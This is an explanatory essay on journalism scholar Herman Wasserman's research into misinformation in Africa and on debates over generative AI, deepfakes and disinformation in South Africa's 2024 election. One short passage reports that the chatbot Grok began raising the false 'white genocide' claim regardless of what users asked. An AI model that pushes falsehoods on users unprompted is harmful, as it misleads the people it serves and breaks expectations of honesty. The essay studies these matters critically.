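# Herman Wasserman on generative AI, misinformation and African elections

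## Who Wasserman is and how he explains misinformation in Africa

Herman Wasserman is a professor of journalism at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, where he chairs the journalism department and directs the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa (CINIA). He studies who produces false information in African societies, why people believe it and pass it on, and what might be done about it. According to the Social Science Research Council's profile *Herman Wasserman*, he took a doctorate in literature and worked as a newspaper journalist before he became an academic, and he has taught at Sheffield, Newcastle, Rhodes and Cape Town. He edits *African Journalism Studies*, which published two of his own papers on media trust and literacy. He writes for general readers in The Conversation, a site where academics explain their research, and in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick.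 CINIA also publishes a newsletter and a podcast. He now comments on generative AI in elections too, but his explanation of why falsehoods spread is older than the technology, and most of the evidence for it comes from fieldwork he did with colleagues between 2018 and 2022.

### The terms

Wasserman and his co-authors usually put "fake news" in quotation marks. The phrase is vague, and Wasserman wrote in a 2022 essay for BusinessLIVE, *Fighting back against the global information disorder*, that Donald Trump used it to attack critics and the press. Researchers prefer narrower terms.

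Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning to harm or deceive, such as a relative's warning about a food scare that never happened. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately to deceive or harm. Wasserman's usual South African example is from 2016, when the public relations firm Bell Pottinger, paid by the wealthy Gupta family, used Twitter bots, hateful websites and fake posts to inflame racial division and deflect allegations that the family had captured the state. True information can also do harm, for instance when someone publishes an opponent's private details. The term "information disorder" covers all three. Information integrity means that people can find accurate, reliable information and take part safely in public debate.

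Astroturfing means faking grassroots support for a position, as Bell Pottinger did with invented Twitter users. An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort by a state or other group to shape opinion. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. People can use it to make deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they didn't, such as a candidate announcing a withdrawal from the race in a cloned voice. The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician caught on a genuine recording can gain by calling it AI-made, once people know that such fakes exist.

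Whether a false story counts as misinformation or disinformation depends on the intent of the person sharing it, not on what they know. Many people in Wasserman's studies forward stories they suspect are false, just in case they are true, and mean no harm by it.

### A history of distrust

Wasserman sees false information in Africa as an old problem with political roots. In an interview with Derome (2024), in *Disinformation in Africa*, he went back to the colonial period, when those in power tightly controlled journalism. People who could not rely on the newspapers used rumour, popular music, humour and satire as parallel channels to undermine the official story. After independence, the new states kept control of information and often owned the few media that existed. Some liberalisation followed in the 1990s, but governments still harass journalists. As a result, he said, people "still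 greatly mistrust even legitimate and independent media".

Such informal channels can carry jokes about the president, true reports that state television will not broadcast, and lies. In Kenya's 2007–8 election crisis, rumours of rigging, ethnic hate speech and calls for violence spread by text message. A South African conspiracy theory holds that Nelson Mandela died in 1985 and that an impostor negotiated the transition to democracy. Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues (2021) cite both cases in *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* and suggest that such a theory may appeal to people who feel powerless and want a better explanation of how things turned out.

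Misinformation in Africa draws on inequality and polarisation. Wasserman told Derome that its recurring themes are tied to local social issues, and that economic and racial inequalities are "fertile ground" for them. Bell Pottinger, for example, exploited South Africa's existing racial wealth gap. Governments make the problem worse. Some spread disinformation themselves, and some shut down the internet, which leaves rumours unanswered. Many pass laws against false news and then use them against their critics, which is why Wasserman, in UCT News' *Information disorder report harnesses Global South responses* (2022), called the issue a "smokescreen" for repression.

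It is hard to say how much of the distrust is historical. Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2021), in *South African government's handling of COVID-19*, found that South Africans were more likely to trust doctors and the World Health Organization than their own government. In their article for The Conversation, which covered a survey of 1,585 social media users, they added that people who disapprove of whoever sends a pro-vaccination message are less likely to trust or share it. This supports the claim that distrust of official sources weakens accurate messages. But the vaccine rollout was stuttering at the time, and the health minister was on special leave during a corruption investigation, so recent events could explain the distrust without colonial history. Most of the continent also shares a history of colonial press control, so that history can't by itself explain why one African country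 differs from another.

### The survey on "fake news" and trust

Wasserman's main collaborator is Dani Madrid-Morales, a journalism scholar now at the University of Sheffield. In 2018 they ran an online survey in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, reusing questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had put to Americans in 2016. They reported the answers of the first 755 people in The Conversation's *Study sheds light on scourge of fake news in Africa*. The journal paper, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales's *An Exploratory Study of "Fake News" and Media Trust* (2019), covers two waves and 1,847 people. A University of Houston press release, *'Fake news,' diminishing media trust and the role of social media* (2019), gives the main figures beside Pew's:

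| Share of respondents who say they | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | US (Pew, 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see false political news fairly regularly (US: often or sometimes) | 90% | 93% | 76% | 71% |
| hardly ever or never see it | 3% | 2% | 8% | 19% |
| have shared a political story they knew was made up | 29% | 18% | 25% | 14% |

Respondents in the first wave also rated their trust in the media. Nigerians trusted the media least, with average scores consistently below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Kenyans and Nigerians trusted international media most, South Africans trusted their local media most, and all three groups trusted social media least.

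The respondents were highly educated, urban and middle class, so the figures describe a minority in each country. The comparison with America is also loose, because Pew questioned its sample two years earlier. The sharing figures differed considerably between the two reports. In the first wave, about one in four Nigerians and one in five South Africans admitted to knowingly sharing a made-up story, but in the full sample the South African share was higher. Africans may not be unusually likely to share false stories. In the first wave, 38% of Kenyans, 28% of Nigerians and 35% of South Africans had shared a story that turned out to be made up. In a British survey that Madrid-Morales and colleagues cite, 42.8% of social media users had passed on false or inaccurate news, though the question was broader.

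The first row of the table needs the most careful interpretation because it records what people believe they have seen. Hameleers and Garnier Ortiz (2024), in *Risk Perceptions of Misinformation Exposure Across Platforms, Issues, Modalities, and Countries*, point out that news users across the world are very worried about false or deceptive information, although measures of actual media exposure suggest that it makes up only a fraction of online information. A figure of 93% may reflect a large amount of false information, or a public that has learned to suspect what it reads.

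The same doubt applies to the survey's best-known finding, that people who feel more exposed to false news trust the media less. In the first-wave article, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales wrote that false information appeared "to be contributing to the erosion of media trust". The journal paper's abstract, however, reports a significant relationship only for South Africa and makes no claim about cause.

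This correlation means that South African respondents who report more false news also tend to report less trust. It can't show which came first. False stories might reduce trust. But someone who already distrusts newspapers will judge more of their contents to be invented, and so will report more exposure without having seen any more false stories. A third possibility is that anger at politicians might both lower trust and raise suspicion. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record what they actually read.

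Wasserman and Madrid-Morales have since moved away from the causal reading. Madrid-Morales and Wasserman (2025), in *Cynical or Critical Media Consumers?*, write that the loss of trust is "not in the first instance due to misinformation" but to a growing gap between journalists and their audiences. They also concede that trust is hard to measure, since surveys rarely define it and respondents may have in mind a story, an outlet or a whole channel. Their South African figures are awkward for the older argument too. Trust in mainstream media rose from 49% to 57% between 2019 and 2024, over years in which, they say, misinformation on the continent surged. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe South African media trust as gradually declining, and they don't reconcile the two statements.)

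### Why people share what they doubt

The survey showed that a sizeable minority knowingly share false stories, but not why they do it. To find out, Madrid-Morales and colleagues held 12 focus groups between August 2019 and January 2020. The participants were 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with one undergraduate and one graduate group in each country. The discussions were in English and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The moderators showed every group two real hoaxes as social media posts, one about plastic rice from China and one about radiation from mobile phones. They then showed a fabricated political story from the group's own country and asked who would share it.

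Participants had two main motives for sharing stories. For health scares, scams and terrorism, the motive was civic duty. One Zambian undergraduate argued that waiting to verify the rice story could kill people, while sharing it would do no harm if it proved false. The other motive was fun, which mattered most for political stories. "As long as it's a joke, I don't need to verify," said a graduate student in Zimbabwe. Most participants said they were not interested in politics and would not share the political story, but those who called themselves politically engaged would share it to support their side, start a debate or mock someone in power.

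The authors connect the joking to the history above, in which satire has long been a way to answer back where the state or an elite controls the news. They found no sign of general hostility to the media, or of the "need for chaos" that researchers in Denmark and the United States had identified behind hostile political rumours. Students checked claims against established outlets, including the BBC. This is slightly at odds with the low trust recorded in the survey, and suggests that people can rate "the media" poorly and still know which newsroom they would believe.

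The study is good evidence that these motives exist but weak evidence of how common they are. The moderators recruited students through their own classes, 69% of the participants studied social sciences, and what students say in front of classmates may differ from what they do in a family WhatsApp group. The study suggests that political culture and the media system shape sharing, with Zimbabweans presenting it as an act of courage and Kenyans and South Africans least inclined to do it, but two groups per country are too few to establish that. Many students blamed their elders for spreading hoaxes, but no older people took part who could respond. In the BusinessLIVE essay Wasserman wrote more broadly of what drives "people's motivations", though the focus groups included only students.

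### Research made elsewhere

Wasserman's broadest claim is that theories and remedies based on the United States and Europe fit African conditions poorly. He and Madrid-Morales reviewed academic journals from 2000 to 2020 and found that the vast majority of articles on disinformation dealt with the Global North. They use "Global South" to refer to political and economic marginalisation as well as geography. Facebook's spending is similarly skewed. According to Wasserman's BusinessLIVE essay, 9% of its users speak English, but English content receives 87% of the money the company spends on fighting disinformation.

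Their edited book *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022) collects cases that the standard models don't cover. Hatfield (2022), in a review subtitled *Why Context Matters*, highlights Edson Tandoc's chapter on societies that prize harmony and respect for seniority, where a younger person may feel unable to correct an older relative's false post. Fact-checks do little good in families where nobody can politely bring them up. According to Emmer's review of the book (2023), the editors use their own chapter to call for larger studies in the South but warn against simply transferring Western concepts and methods.

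Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) has funded the work that follows from this. Wasserman edited a first report in 2022, which mapped the groups that counter false information in four world regions. He then led a second project, for which IDRC's *Resisting information disorder in the Global South* lists funding of 1.15 million Canadian dollars over 36 months. The second project's summary volume, the Center for Information Integrity in Africa's *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* (2026), treats the problem as structural and points to concentrated media ownership, fragile regulation and platforms built for engagement. The sub-Saharan part of the first report, Research ICT Africa's *Meeting the challenges of information disorder in the Global South*, drew mostly on literature in English and acknowledges that it missed most of the research from francophone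 countries.

Other researchers on the continent share the complaint. Mare, Mabweazara and Moyo, in *"Fake News" and Cyber-Propaganda in Sub-Saharan Africa*, object to the "Western gaze" in the field. Capacity4dev's *Testing the fault lines*, which examines fake election content from South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, also concludes that local context is needed to understand it. The research gap is real, but it is less clear from Wasserman's own data that the imported theories fail. The trust survey used an American questionnaire. The wish to warn others, the strongest motive in the focus groups, had already been found in Singapore, and British users most often say they share news to express their feelings or inform others. The clearest differences are in the role of satire and the relation between the press and the state. Wasserman himself cautions, in The Conversation's *Lessons from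 the Global South on how to counter harmful information*, that the South is not uniform either.

The survey and the focus groups predate the wide use of generative AI. The second of them ended in January 2020, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The findings on motive probably still apply, since the urge to warn one's family doesn't depend on how someone made a picture. The findings on detection seem less likely to hold. Students said they recognised the fabricated political story by its poor editing, its odd layout and the fact that they had not seen it in the mainstream media. Generative AI can easily fix the editing and layout, so readers would be left with checking whether a trusted newsroom had reported the story.

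## What Wasserman says about generative AI, and how others see the danger

Wasserman has written about AI only briefly. His clearest statement is in *Are South African newsrooms ready for Elections 2024?* (2024), an article he wrote with Michael Markovitz, who heads a media think tank at the University of Pretoria's business school. Daily Maverick published it in February 2024, three months before South Africa's general election. Most of the article is about newsrooms, politicians and foreign governments. Wasserman and Markovitz discuss AI in two short paragraphs near the end, where they name three worrying uses of it and then rank it below older threats.

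### Three uses of AI

One use is astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, with large language models such as ChatGPT. Someone who wants a policy to look popular could ask the model for several hundred short posts in favour of it, each in a different voice, and publish each from a different account. Readers, journalists and politicians may then conclude that the view is common. Astroturfing existed long before AI, but it required paying many writers or repeating the same few messages, and repetition often exposes such campaigns. A language model can write varied posts for almost nothing.

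The authors also listed bot accounts, which are social media accounts run by software. They can follow people, repost messages and push a hashtag all day, making a topic look busier than it is. None of this requires generative AI, but a language model can also write original posts and answer people who challenge them, which lets a bot pass for a person for longer. The operator still has to get the accounts past the platform's checks and find them followers.

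Finally, they mentioned "deep fake" images that impersonate politicians. An AI system makes these by copying photographs or recordings of the politician, which are plentiful because politicians appear in public so often. A fake confession to bribery would do the most damage the night before a vote, when the politician and the fact-checkers have little time to respond.

### Why he ranked AI lower

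Wasserman and Markovitz wrote that AI might disrupt the election, but that attacks on journalists and smear campaigns against politicians were more likely to threaten its integrity. They counted online gender-based violence and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among these attacks. They didn't explain why they thought these threats were more likely, but the rest of the article suggests their reasoning.

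The authors argued that South Africa's divisions of race, ethnicity and class leave the country open to disinformation campaigns. Their main example was Bell Pottinger's campaign for the Guptas, which used the slogan "white monopoly capital" to blame white South Africans for keeping black South Africans poor. The firm faked support for that message years before ChatGPT existed. The campaign also drew attention away from corruption allegations against Jacob Zuma, then the president.

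Foreign governments could exploit the same divisions. Wasserman and Markovitz reported speculation that operatives backed by Russia, Israel, China and the United States might be active during the election, and expected such operatives to use South Africans' disagreements over Ukraine and Gaza. They named no actual operation, so this part of the argument is weaker than the Bell Pottinger example. They were already concerned that local politicians, without outside help, had made xenophobia acceptable in campaigning, from the anti-migrant movement Operation Dudula to some of the bigger parties.

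Newsrooms would have to respond to all of this after severe job losses. A reporter with no time to check a claim may just repeat it next to the other side's reply, which the authors warned can entrench polarisation. It makes sense to rank attacks on journalists high among the dangers, because a reporter who drops a story because of threats can't expose a smear or a deepfake.

The ranking is flawed because it compares a technology with things people can use it to do. Someone can run a smear campaign with deepfakes, or harass a journalist with AI-made sexual images. The most sensible reading is that Wasserman and Markovitz expected most smears and harassment in 2024 to happen without AI. That forecast covered one election and the tools of early 2024, so it doesn't imply that AI will never matter much. The Bell Pottinger case shows that a campaign can do great damage without generative AI, but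 that campaign took a British public relations firm and a very rich client, so the case isn't evidence of what happens once a local activist can do something similar alone.

### What he has said since

Wasserman returned to the subject on 23 July 2024, eight weeks after the vote, in his inaugural lecture at Stellenbosch, *Making media matter* (2024). He called generative AI a "new weapon in the arsenal of political disinformation" and again named deepfakes and astroturfing. This sounds more alarmed than the February article, but it is a single sentence after a passage on Bell Pottinger and foreign support for South African political factions. Later in the lecture he said that disinformation is rooted in social attitudes and political polarisation more than in a lack of correct information. That view is compatible with calling AI a new weapon, so the lecture doesn't overturn the earlier ranking.

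Wasserman's concern about AI's effect on news was mainly whether news organisations could survive financially. He said that language models can produce the routine parts of journalism cheaply and that chatbots may send fewer readers to news sites. He gave three reasons for the worldwide decline in trust in the media: populist politicians, audiences who feel excluded from the news, and the deluge of disinformation. He didn't list AI as a reason, although it could add to the disinformation.

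The biography in the published lecture lists OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, among the organisations Wasserman has consulted for, but gives no dates or details. Nothing in his remarks suggests that this work softened them, but it is relevant when weighing his view that other threats matter more.

On 10 March 2025, Wasserman gave a talk called "Deepfakes, Chatbots, and Disinformation". He discussed the growing threat of disinformation to democracies and a range of solutions, according to Stellenbosch University's *Prof Wasserman discuss information integrity at Thought Leader Event 2025* (2025). The talk's title gives AI more prominence than he had given it before, but the university's summary does not include a claim that AI had overtaken the older threats.

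Wasserman's notes to readers in *Under the Influence*, the newsletter of his centre, CINIA, mostly concern subjects other than generative AI. In the first issue, in February 2025, he wrote about Meta's decision to roll back fact-checking in the United States and Elon Musk's amplification of Donald Trump's unfounded claims about land expropriation in South Africa. That year the centre's podcast, *For Facts' Sake*, had episodes on Meta, lawsuits that silence journalists, and cuts to American funding.

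In May 2025 Wasserman wrote about the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Trump had put to the country's president. He traced the story to local sources and said social media users had amplified it. Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, had recently begun bringing up the same falsehood whatever people asked it. The reading list in CINIA's *Centre for Information Integrity in Africa monthly newsletter* included another journalist's article about this, but Wasserman's own note didn't mention it. The Grok case doesn't fit easily with his 2024 list, in which people use AI to deceive others on social media, because here the chatbot itself introduced the false story.

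By September 2025, Wasserman had announced in CINIA's *Under the Influence* that a new three-year project with Canadian funding would promote "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" and media literacy, and counter disinformation and online gender-based violence. The centre had also hired Karen Allen, who documented AI disinformation around elections in Africa and Europe with the German researcher Christopher Nehring. According to DW, Allen and Nehring found that most such campaigns aim to undermine electoral authorities and processes, though Wasserman hasn't endorsed this finding.

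In March 2026 Wasserman wrote about the coming local elections in CINIA's newsletter (2026). He called for accurate information and a safe, participatory information ecosystem, and didn't mention AI. A month earlier Mosotho Moepya, chair of the Electoral Commission of South Africa (IEC), had called generative AI the "primary challenge" of the same elections, according to Knysna-Plett Herald's *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk* (2026). There is little sign that Wasserman has changed his ranking of threats since 2024. But the newsletter pieces are short notes on the month's news, and leaving AI out of one is weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

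### The case for a new danger

In *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*, Phumzile Van Damme (2024), a South African disinformation researcher and former member of parliament, was much more worried about the same vote. Her argument is largely about audio. Many South Africans saw through a deepfake endorsement by Donald Trump before the election, but she thought the voice was convincing and that the endorsement's improbability gave it away. If a cloned voice of a local politician said roughly what people expected, listeners would have nothing odd to notice. Capacity4dev's study of fake election content in four African countries supports her concern about audio, since its researchers found deepfake voice recordings especially difficult to verify.

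She then considered how such a recording would travel. About 93% of South Africa's internet users rely on WhatsApp, where no moderator screens what people send. A "super influencer" with a large following could launch a fake, and people would forward it to friends and relatives in good faith, especially those who can't afford news behind a paywall. Her example of such an influencer is Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, whose posts celebrated the looting in July 2021, during unrest that left more than 300 people dead. Van Damme also rejected the comforting idea that too few Africans are online for AI fakes to matter. South Africa had about 45 million internet users in January 2024. She did allow that the country's free press and independent courts offer some protection. (She later worked on Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa’s 2024 Elections*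 (2025), a study of what happened at the vote.)

Most of this route existed before generative AI. Influencers, family WhatsApp groups and paywalls would help an ordinary rumour spread just as well. In her account, AI adds the convincing voice.

Chinasa Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, described the danger across Africa in *African Democracy in the Era of Generative Disinformation* (2024). She argued that AI makes false content easier to produce and that people often can't recognise it. She also argued that platforms protect Africans badly, because they lack moderation for audio and their automated filters handle many African languages poorly. She described a "deluge" of AI content at Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, including fake endorsements from Hollywood actors and American presidents. Hours before voting, an AI-made recording circulated in which a candidate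 seemed to discuss rigging the result. Another recording, supposedly of a call between a different candidate and a religious leader, appeared after the election, and people still dispute whether AI produced it.

Some of Okolo's other examples are weaker. She listed Burkina Faso among the countries where AI propaganda was suspected of swaying elections or precipitating coups, but the AI-made videos there, which praised the new military regime, appeared after the coup of September 2022. In Gabon, an odd-looking video of President Ali Bongo raised doubts in December 2018 about his fitness to rule, and a failed coup followed in January. If the video was genuine, suspicion caused the harm without any deepfake. Okolo also cited Wasserman and Madrid-Morales's survey as evidence that Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans regularly encounter disinformation, although the survey recorded only what respondents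 believed they had seen.

The Gabon case points to the liar's dividend, a danger that Wasserman's list leaves out. According to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, politicians have already dismissed genuine clips of their own controversial statements as deepfakes. Before AI, a recording made it difficult for politicians to deny what they had said. South Africans may be receptive to such excuses, since 81% of them doubt whether the information they receive is true, according to a Reuters Institute figure that Wasserman quoted in his lecture.

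### The case that the alarm is a distraction

The Kenyan journalist Odanga Madung argued in The Guardian in 2023 that alarm about AI distracts from the harm that platforms' algorithms already do. These algorithms choose which posts each user sees, and if they favour posts that provoke strong reactions, an enraging lie will reach more people than a dull correction, whether a person or a language model wrote the lie. There were already more false posts than anyone could read, so on this view adding more matters less than how the algorithms select a few of them for a large audience. Alarm about AI can also suit the platforms, because a company can pledge to fight deepfakes without changing how it ranks posts.

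Kenya's elections give some support to this. GNET recounts how the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested citizens' data for Uhuru Kenyatta's campaigns, and how the Israeli firm Team Jorge later used hacking and social media bots against William Ruto, who won anyway. Better evidence comes from Okolo's paper, which notes that Meta reported a 70% reduction in the spread of highly forwarded messages from the forwarding limits it introduced in April 2020. The figure is Meta's own and covers true messages as well as false ones. Still, it suggests that a platform can greatly reduce how far messages spread without changing how people make them.

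The argument about algorithms works less well for private WhatsApp chats, the channel Van Damme worried about most, because friends and relatives choose which messages people see there. Wasserman is closer to Madung than to Van Damme, because his newsletter notes put much of the blame on platform owners. But he also sees a cause in people's existing fears and resentments, which a better algorithm wouldn't remove.

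### A new danger or cheaper old methods

Few people dispute that AI makes deception cheaper, but they disagree about how much that matters. The Munich Security Conference concluded that AI lowers the entry threshold for disinformation but had a negligible effect on the elections of 2024. DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024) gives AI "only a limited role" in that country's elections. Mzekandaba's *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (2026) reports a more worried view from Tom Gshlain, a digital researcher at South Africa's Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change. He warned in October 2026 that low-cost tools let malicious actors deceive large numbers of people with highly accurate fakes.

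Wasserman's account implies that generative AI matters fairly little where money was never the obstacle. A rich family or a foreign state could already pay for a campaign, and its success depended on whether the message fitted a division that people felt. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, similarly describes AI-made disinformation as a multiplier of existing tensions. But the multiplying effect can be large, so someone could accept everything Wasserman says about causes and still expect AI to do a great deal of harm.

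Cost matters more for small targets. It would hardly have been worth hiring a public relations firm in London to mislead the voters of one municipal ward. In 2026, Moepya warned that he expected a shift from broad national untruths to "ward-specific deceptions". If he is right, cheap tools will bring the old method of disinformation campaigns to voters whom nobody previously bothered to deceive.

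Van Damme and Okolo also claim that people can no longer rely on their own ears, a point that has little to do with cost. This is their main disagreement with Wasserman, and researchers could in principle test it by looking at who believes a good fake. If the fake convinces mainly people who already disliked its target, social division is the main reason it works, and AI supplies the material. If it also convinces people with no such grudge because the voice sounds real, AI has created a danger that Wasserman's explanation doesn't cover.

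## What happened in South Africa's 2024 election and since

South Africans voted on 29 May 2024. The African National Congress (ANC), which had governed since 1994, won about 40% of the vote and lost its parliamentary majority for the first time. According to *Expectations versus reality* (2024), a review by the South African fact-checking organisation Africa Check, fact-checkers had prepared for a flood of fake videos of President Cyril Ramaphosa and AI-made pictures of mystery ballot boxes. Instead, they mostly found a few clumsy videos of famous people and many false claims that did not involve AI.

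### The Trump, Biden and Eminem videos

The most widely shared fake showed Donald Trump urging South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), a party about six months old and led by Jacob Zuma. It first appeared on TikTok. On 9 March Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, posted it on X, where it got more than 150,000 views and was labelled "manipulated media", according to DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Africa Check used a reverse image search of screenshots to trace the footage to a 2017 NBC News interview, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring, 2025). The maker allegedly used Parrot AI, which reads a typed script in a celebrity's voice.

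It is hard to say how many viewers the video fooled. Van Damme noted that some X users weren't sure whether it was real. Others probably shared it as a joke, like the students in Wasserman's focus groups who passed on political stories for fun. Zuma-Sambudla added several laughing emojis, so DFRLab thinks she knew it was fake. Two other X users replied with fake Trumps of their own, one backing the Inkatha Freedom Party and the other Julius Malema's far-left Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF).

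Another video appeared to show Joe Biden threatening to impose sanctions on South Africa if the ANC won. It also began on TikTok, and resurfaced on Facebook and X after disappearing from there. One X user who shared it credited "AI Joe Biden". Africa Check, which debunked the video, had received a copy through a tip line for suspicious WhatsApp messages, so it had also reached private chats. DFRLab gives no view count for it.

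The third fake, from February, used footage of a 2009 interview with the rapper Eminem and made him seem to curse the ANC and support the EFF. Pro-EFF and pro-MK accounts both spread it. After it disappeared from TikTok, a page called Flipside Radar posted it on Instagram as humour, and Instagram added a warning with a link to Africa Check's debunking. DFRLab has no view count for this video either.

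All three were poor fakes. Africa Check described static, glitchy figures with robotic speech, and some of the election's deepfakes still carried the watermark of the tool that made them. Even so, people viewed them hundreds of thousands of times.

### False claims that needed no AI

Most of the false information Africa Check saw consisted of real pictures with false captions, invented memos and headlines, and bad edits. One set of posts passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK rally.

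A particularly stubborn rumour held that if you don't vote, your vote goes to the ANC. DFRLab found versions of it from 2011, and the IEC had already denied it in 2019. Daily Maverick's video debunking the rumour drew nearly 150,000 views on TikTok, about as many as Zuma-Sambudla's fake Trump drew on X. When Africa Check posted its own debunking, one user asked how anyone could know that Africa Check was genuine. (The presenter of that video was an AI character called Zanele.)

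The most serious false claims were about the count. The Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change (CABC) found that X accounts aligned with MK were already making coordinated attempts to discredit the IEC in the first half of March, according to allAfrica's *Will South Africa's Voters Survive the Disinformation Deluge?* (2024). On 26 May, three days before the vote, MK members stormed IEC storage facilities and posted pictures of blank ballot boxes, implying that someone was stealing votes. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation compares this to the "Big Lie" campaigns about stolen elections in the United States and Brazil. Researchers warned the public early about the claim that votes were being stolen. MK pushed the claim less hard after doing better than expected, but still challenged the results in court.

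MK's claim that the count was rigged needed only a phone camera and a false caption. It was more dangerous than the Trump video, because someone who believes the claim has a reason to reject any result. This supports Wasserman's ranking of AI below older threats. But the threats he ranked above AI were attacks on journalists and smears against politicians, which don't include lies about the count.

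### The reviews that found a limited role

DFRLab's review consists of case studies. It describes the volume of AI content as "quite limited" compared with traditional disinformation, but gives no figures for either. Africa Check drew on claims it had checked and also gives no totals.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation study used indirect indicators: the spread of AI disinformation, the extent of foreign interference, and changes in trust in government and the media. It identified few AI incidents and no notable fall in trust linked to them. However, trust in the news had fallen from a peak of 61% in 2022, during the period when generative AI became widely available, although it was still higher in 2024 than in 2019. A national average can't show whether AI caused the drop.

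The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank, ran a larger study over a year. Its *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks* reports that the study used 1.2 million documents from X and more than 177,000 from Facebook. The researchers found that the IEC was a primary target of coordinated campaigns, and that MK and EFF supporters were the loudest groups and appeared to have benefited from paid influencers. One influencer claimed that Russian agents had paid him up to 50 rand (about $2.70) for each post he liked. The ISS could not verify his claim.

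The ISS and a data firm, Murmur Intelligence, looked for AI content in complaints to Real411, a website where the public can report harmful posts. Seven of about 250 complaints (about 3%) involved AI. Allen and Nehring, who had access to the unpublished findings, report that interest in each item peaked and then fell quickly, and that much of the material appeared months before the vote. They add that Real411 is unlikely to have captured all the AI content in circulation.

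These reviews agree, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation paper cites Africa Check in support of its conclusion, and Aldu Cornelissen, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the ISS study. Many of DFRLab's AI examples also came from Africa Check.

### The WhatsApp study

Gregory Gondwe, a journalism scholar who had worked with Wasserman on the six-country focus groups, saw a much larger role for AI. In *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (2025), he calls deepfakes "a major feature of electoral disinformation on WhatsApp". His assistants joined 47 politically active groups, some through public links and others with an administrator's permission. They collected 22,384 messages that 6,283 people posted between 26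 February and 30 June 2024. An AI fact-checking tool analysed the messages, and human coders checked its work. Of the false or misleading messages, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity and 27% imitated news reports.

The study's most useful findings are about how people received the fakes. MK supporters welcomed the Trump video as a diplomatic breakthrough. In one case, three people who linked the groups passed it from one with more than 500 people to five others. When members posted fact-checks, others often dismissed them as "mainstream manipulation" or foreign interference.

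Gondwe also describes deepfake audio of Malema calling on people to reclaim land from white South Africans. This is much closer to what Van Damme feared than a deepfake of Trump is, because Malema's politics make such a statement believable. Neither DFRLab nor Africa Check mentions these clips in its review.

The study is weaker on how common deepfakes were. Gondwe doesn't report how many of the 22,384 messages contained AI material, and the percentages above cover false messages of every kind. He gives 158,000 as an upper bound on the Trump video's reach, which he calculated by adding the membership of WhatsApp groups to view counts from sites such as TikTok. He describes his figure for the Eminem video, 173,000, as the combined membership of the groups where it circulated. But WhatsApp limits a group to 1,024 people, so 47 full groups would hold only about 48,000. The figure must include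 groups outside his sample, and he doesn't explain how he counted them.

### Why the answers differ

Gondwe and the reviewers may all be right about what they saw. The reviews relied mainly on public posts and complaints, and members of an MK WhatsApp group could still applaud a video that X users mocked. But Gondwe chose politically active groups, which probably contain far more political fakes than an ordinary family chat.

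Another difference is that the reviews compared AI content with all other false content, whereas Gondwe concentrated on the items people shared most. AI could account for 3% of complaints and still be used to make one of the best-known clips of the campaign.

Platforms don't routinely label AI content, so researchers depend on people to notice and report it. Viewers may report a robotic Trump with a watermark but won't report a cloned voice that sounds real, so Africa Check's finding that the fakes were poorly made may partly reflect which fakes people catch. Researchers also had trouble getting data. allAfrica's *Lies, Damned Lies and Dodgy Data* describes South African activists who wanted to trace propaganda after the vote but were hindered by high costs and closed platforms.

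AI-generated text is even harder to detect, because a short post has no visual flaws such as a distorted face. Wasserman had warned of language models writing posts for fake grassroots campaigns. Allen and Nehring describe how researchers at Clemson University caught a network of X accounts that used ChatGPT to praise Rwanda's government, because the operators had accidentally left their instructions to the chatbot in the posts. These reviews could all have missed a more careful network in South Africa.

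Counting every fake wouldn't show how they affected votes. An MK supporter who enjoyed the Trump video probably meant to vote for MK anyway, while a single convincing recording the night before an election might change many minds. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the fake. Nehring and a colleague have tried comparing the last polls before a late deepfake with the official result, but other events in the final days could also explain any difference. The method also doesn't work for a video that appeared eleven weeks before the vote. Effects on trust are slower and even harder to isolate. DFRLab found no evidence that AI content changed the 2024 result, but that doesn't show it had no effect.

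### The liar's dividend in practice

Mauritius is the clearest African example of a politician calling unwelcome material fake. Its prime minister dismissed leaked information as AI-made, then lost an election he had looked certain to win. Allen and Nehring treat this as the only African election in which AI disinformation made a decisive difference. That seems too strong, since voters may have punished him for what the leak revealed rather than for his excuse. Either way, the excuse didn't save him, so politicians can't count on the liar's dividend.

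In 2024, Glynnis Breytenbach of the Democratic Alliance (DA) dismissed an audio clip attributed to her as "not even a good fake". Africa Check lists it among the reported impersonations, and there is no sign that she was lying. But most listeners could not test the clip and had to decide whether to believe her. Neither Africa Check nor DFRLab describes a South African politician successfully dismissing a genuine recording as fake that year.

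Such an excuse may be getting easier to believe. An IEC survey found that the share of respondents confident in recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, according to allAfrica's *Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). Only 18% regularly verify election information before liking or sharing it. The fall in confidence may have causes other than AI, and some of it may be healthy if people had overrated their ability.

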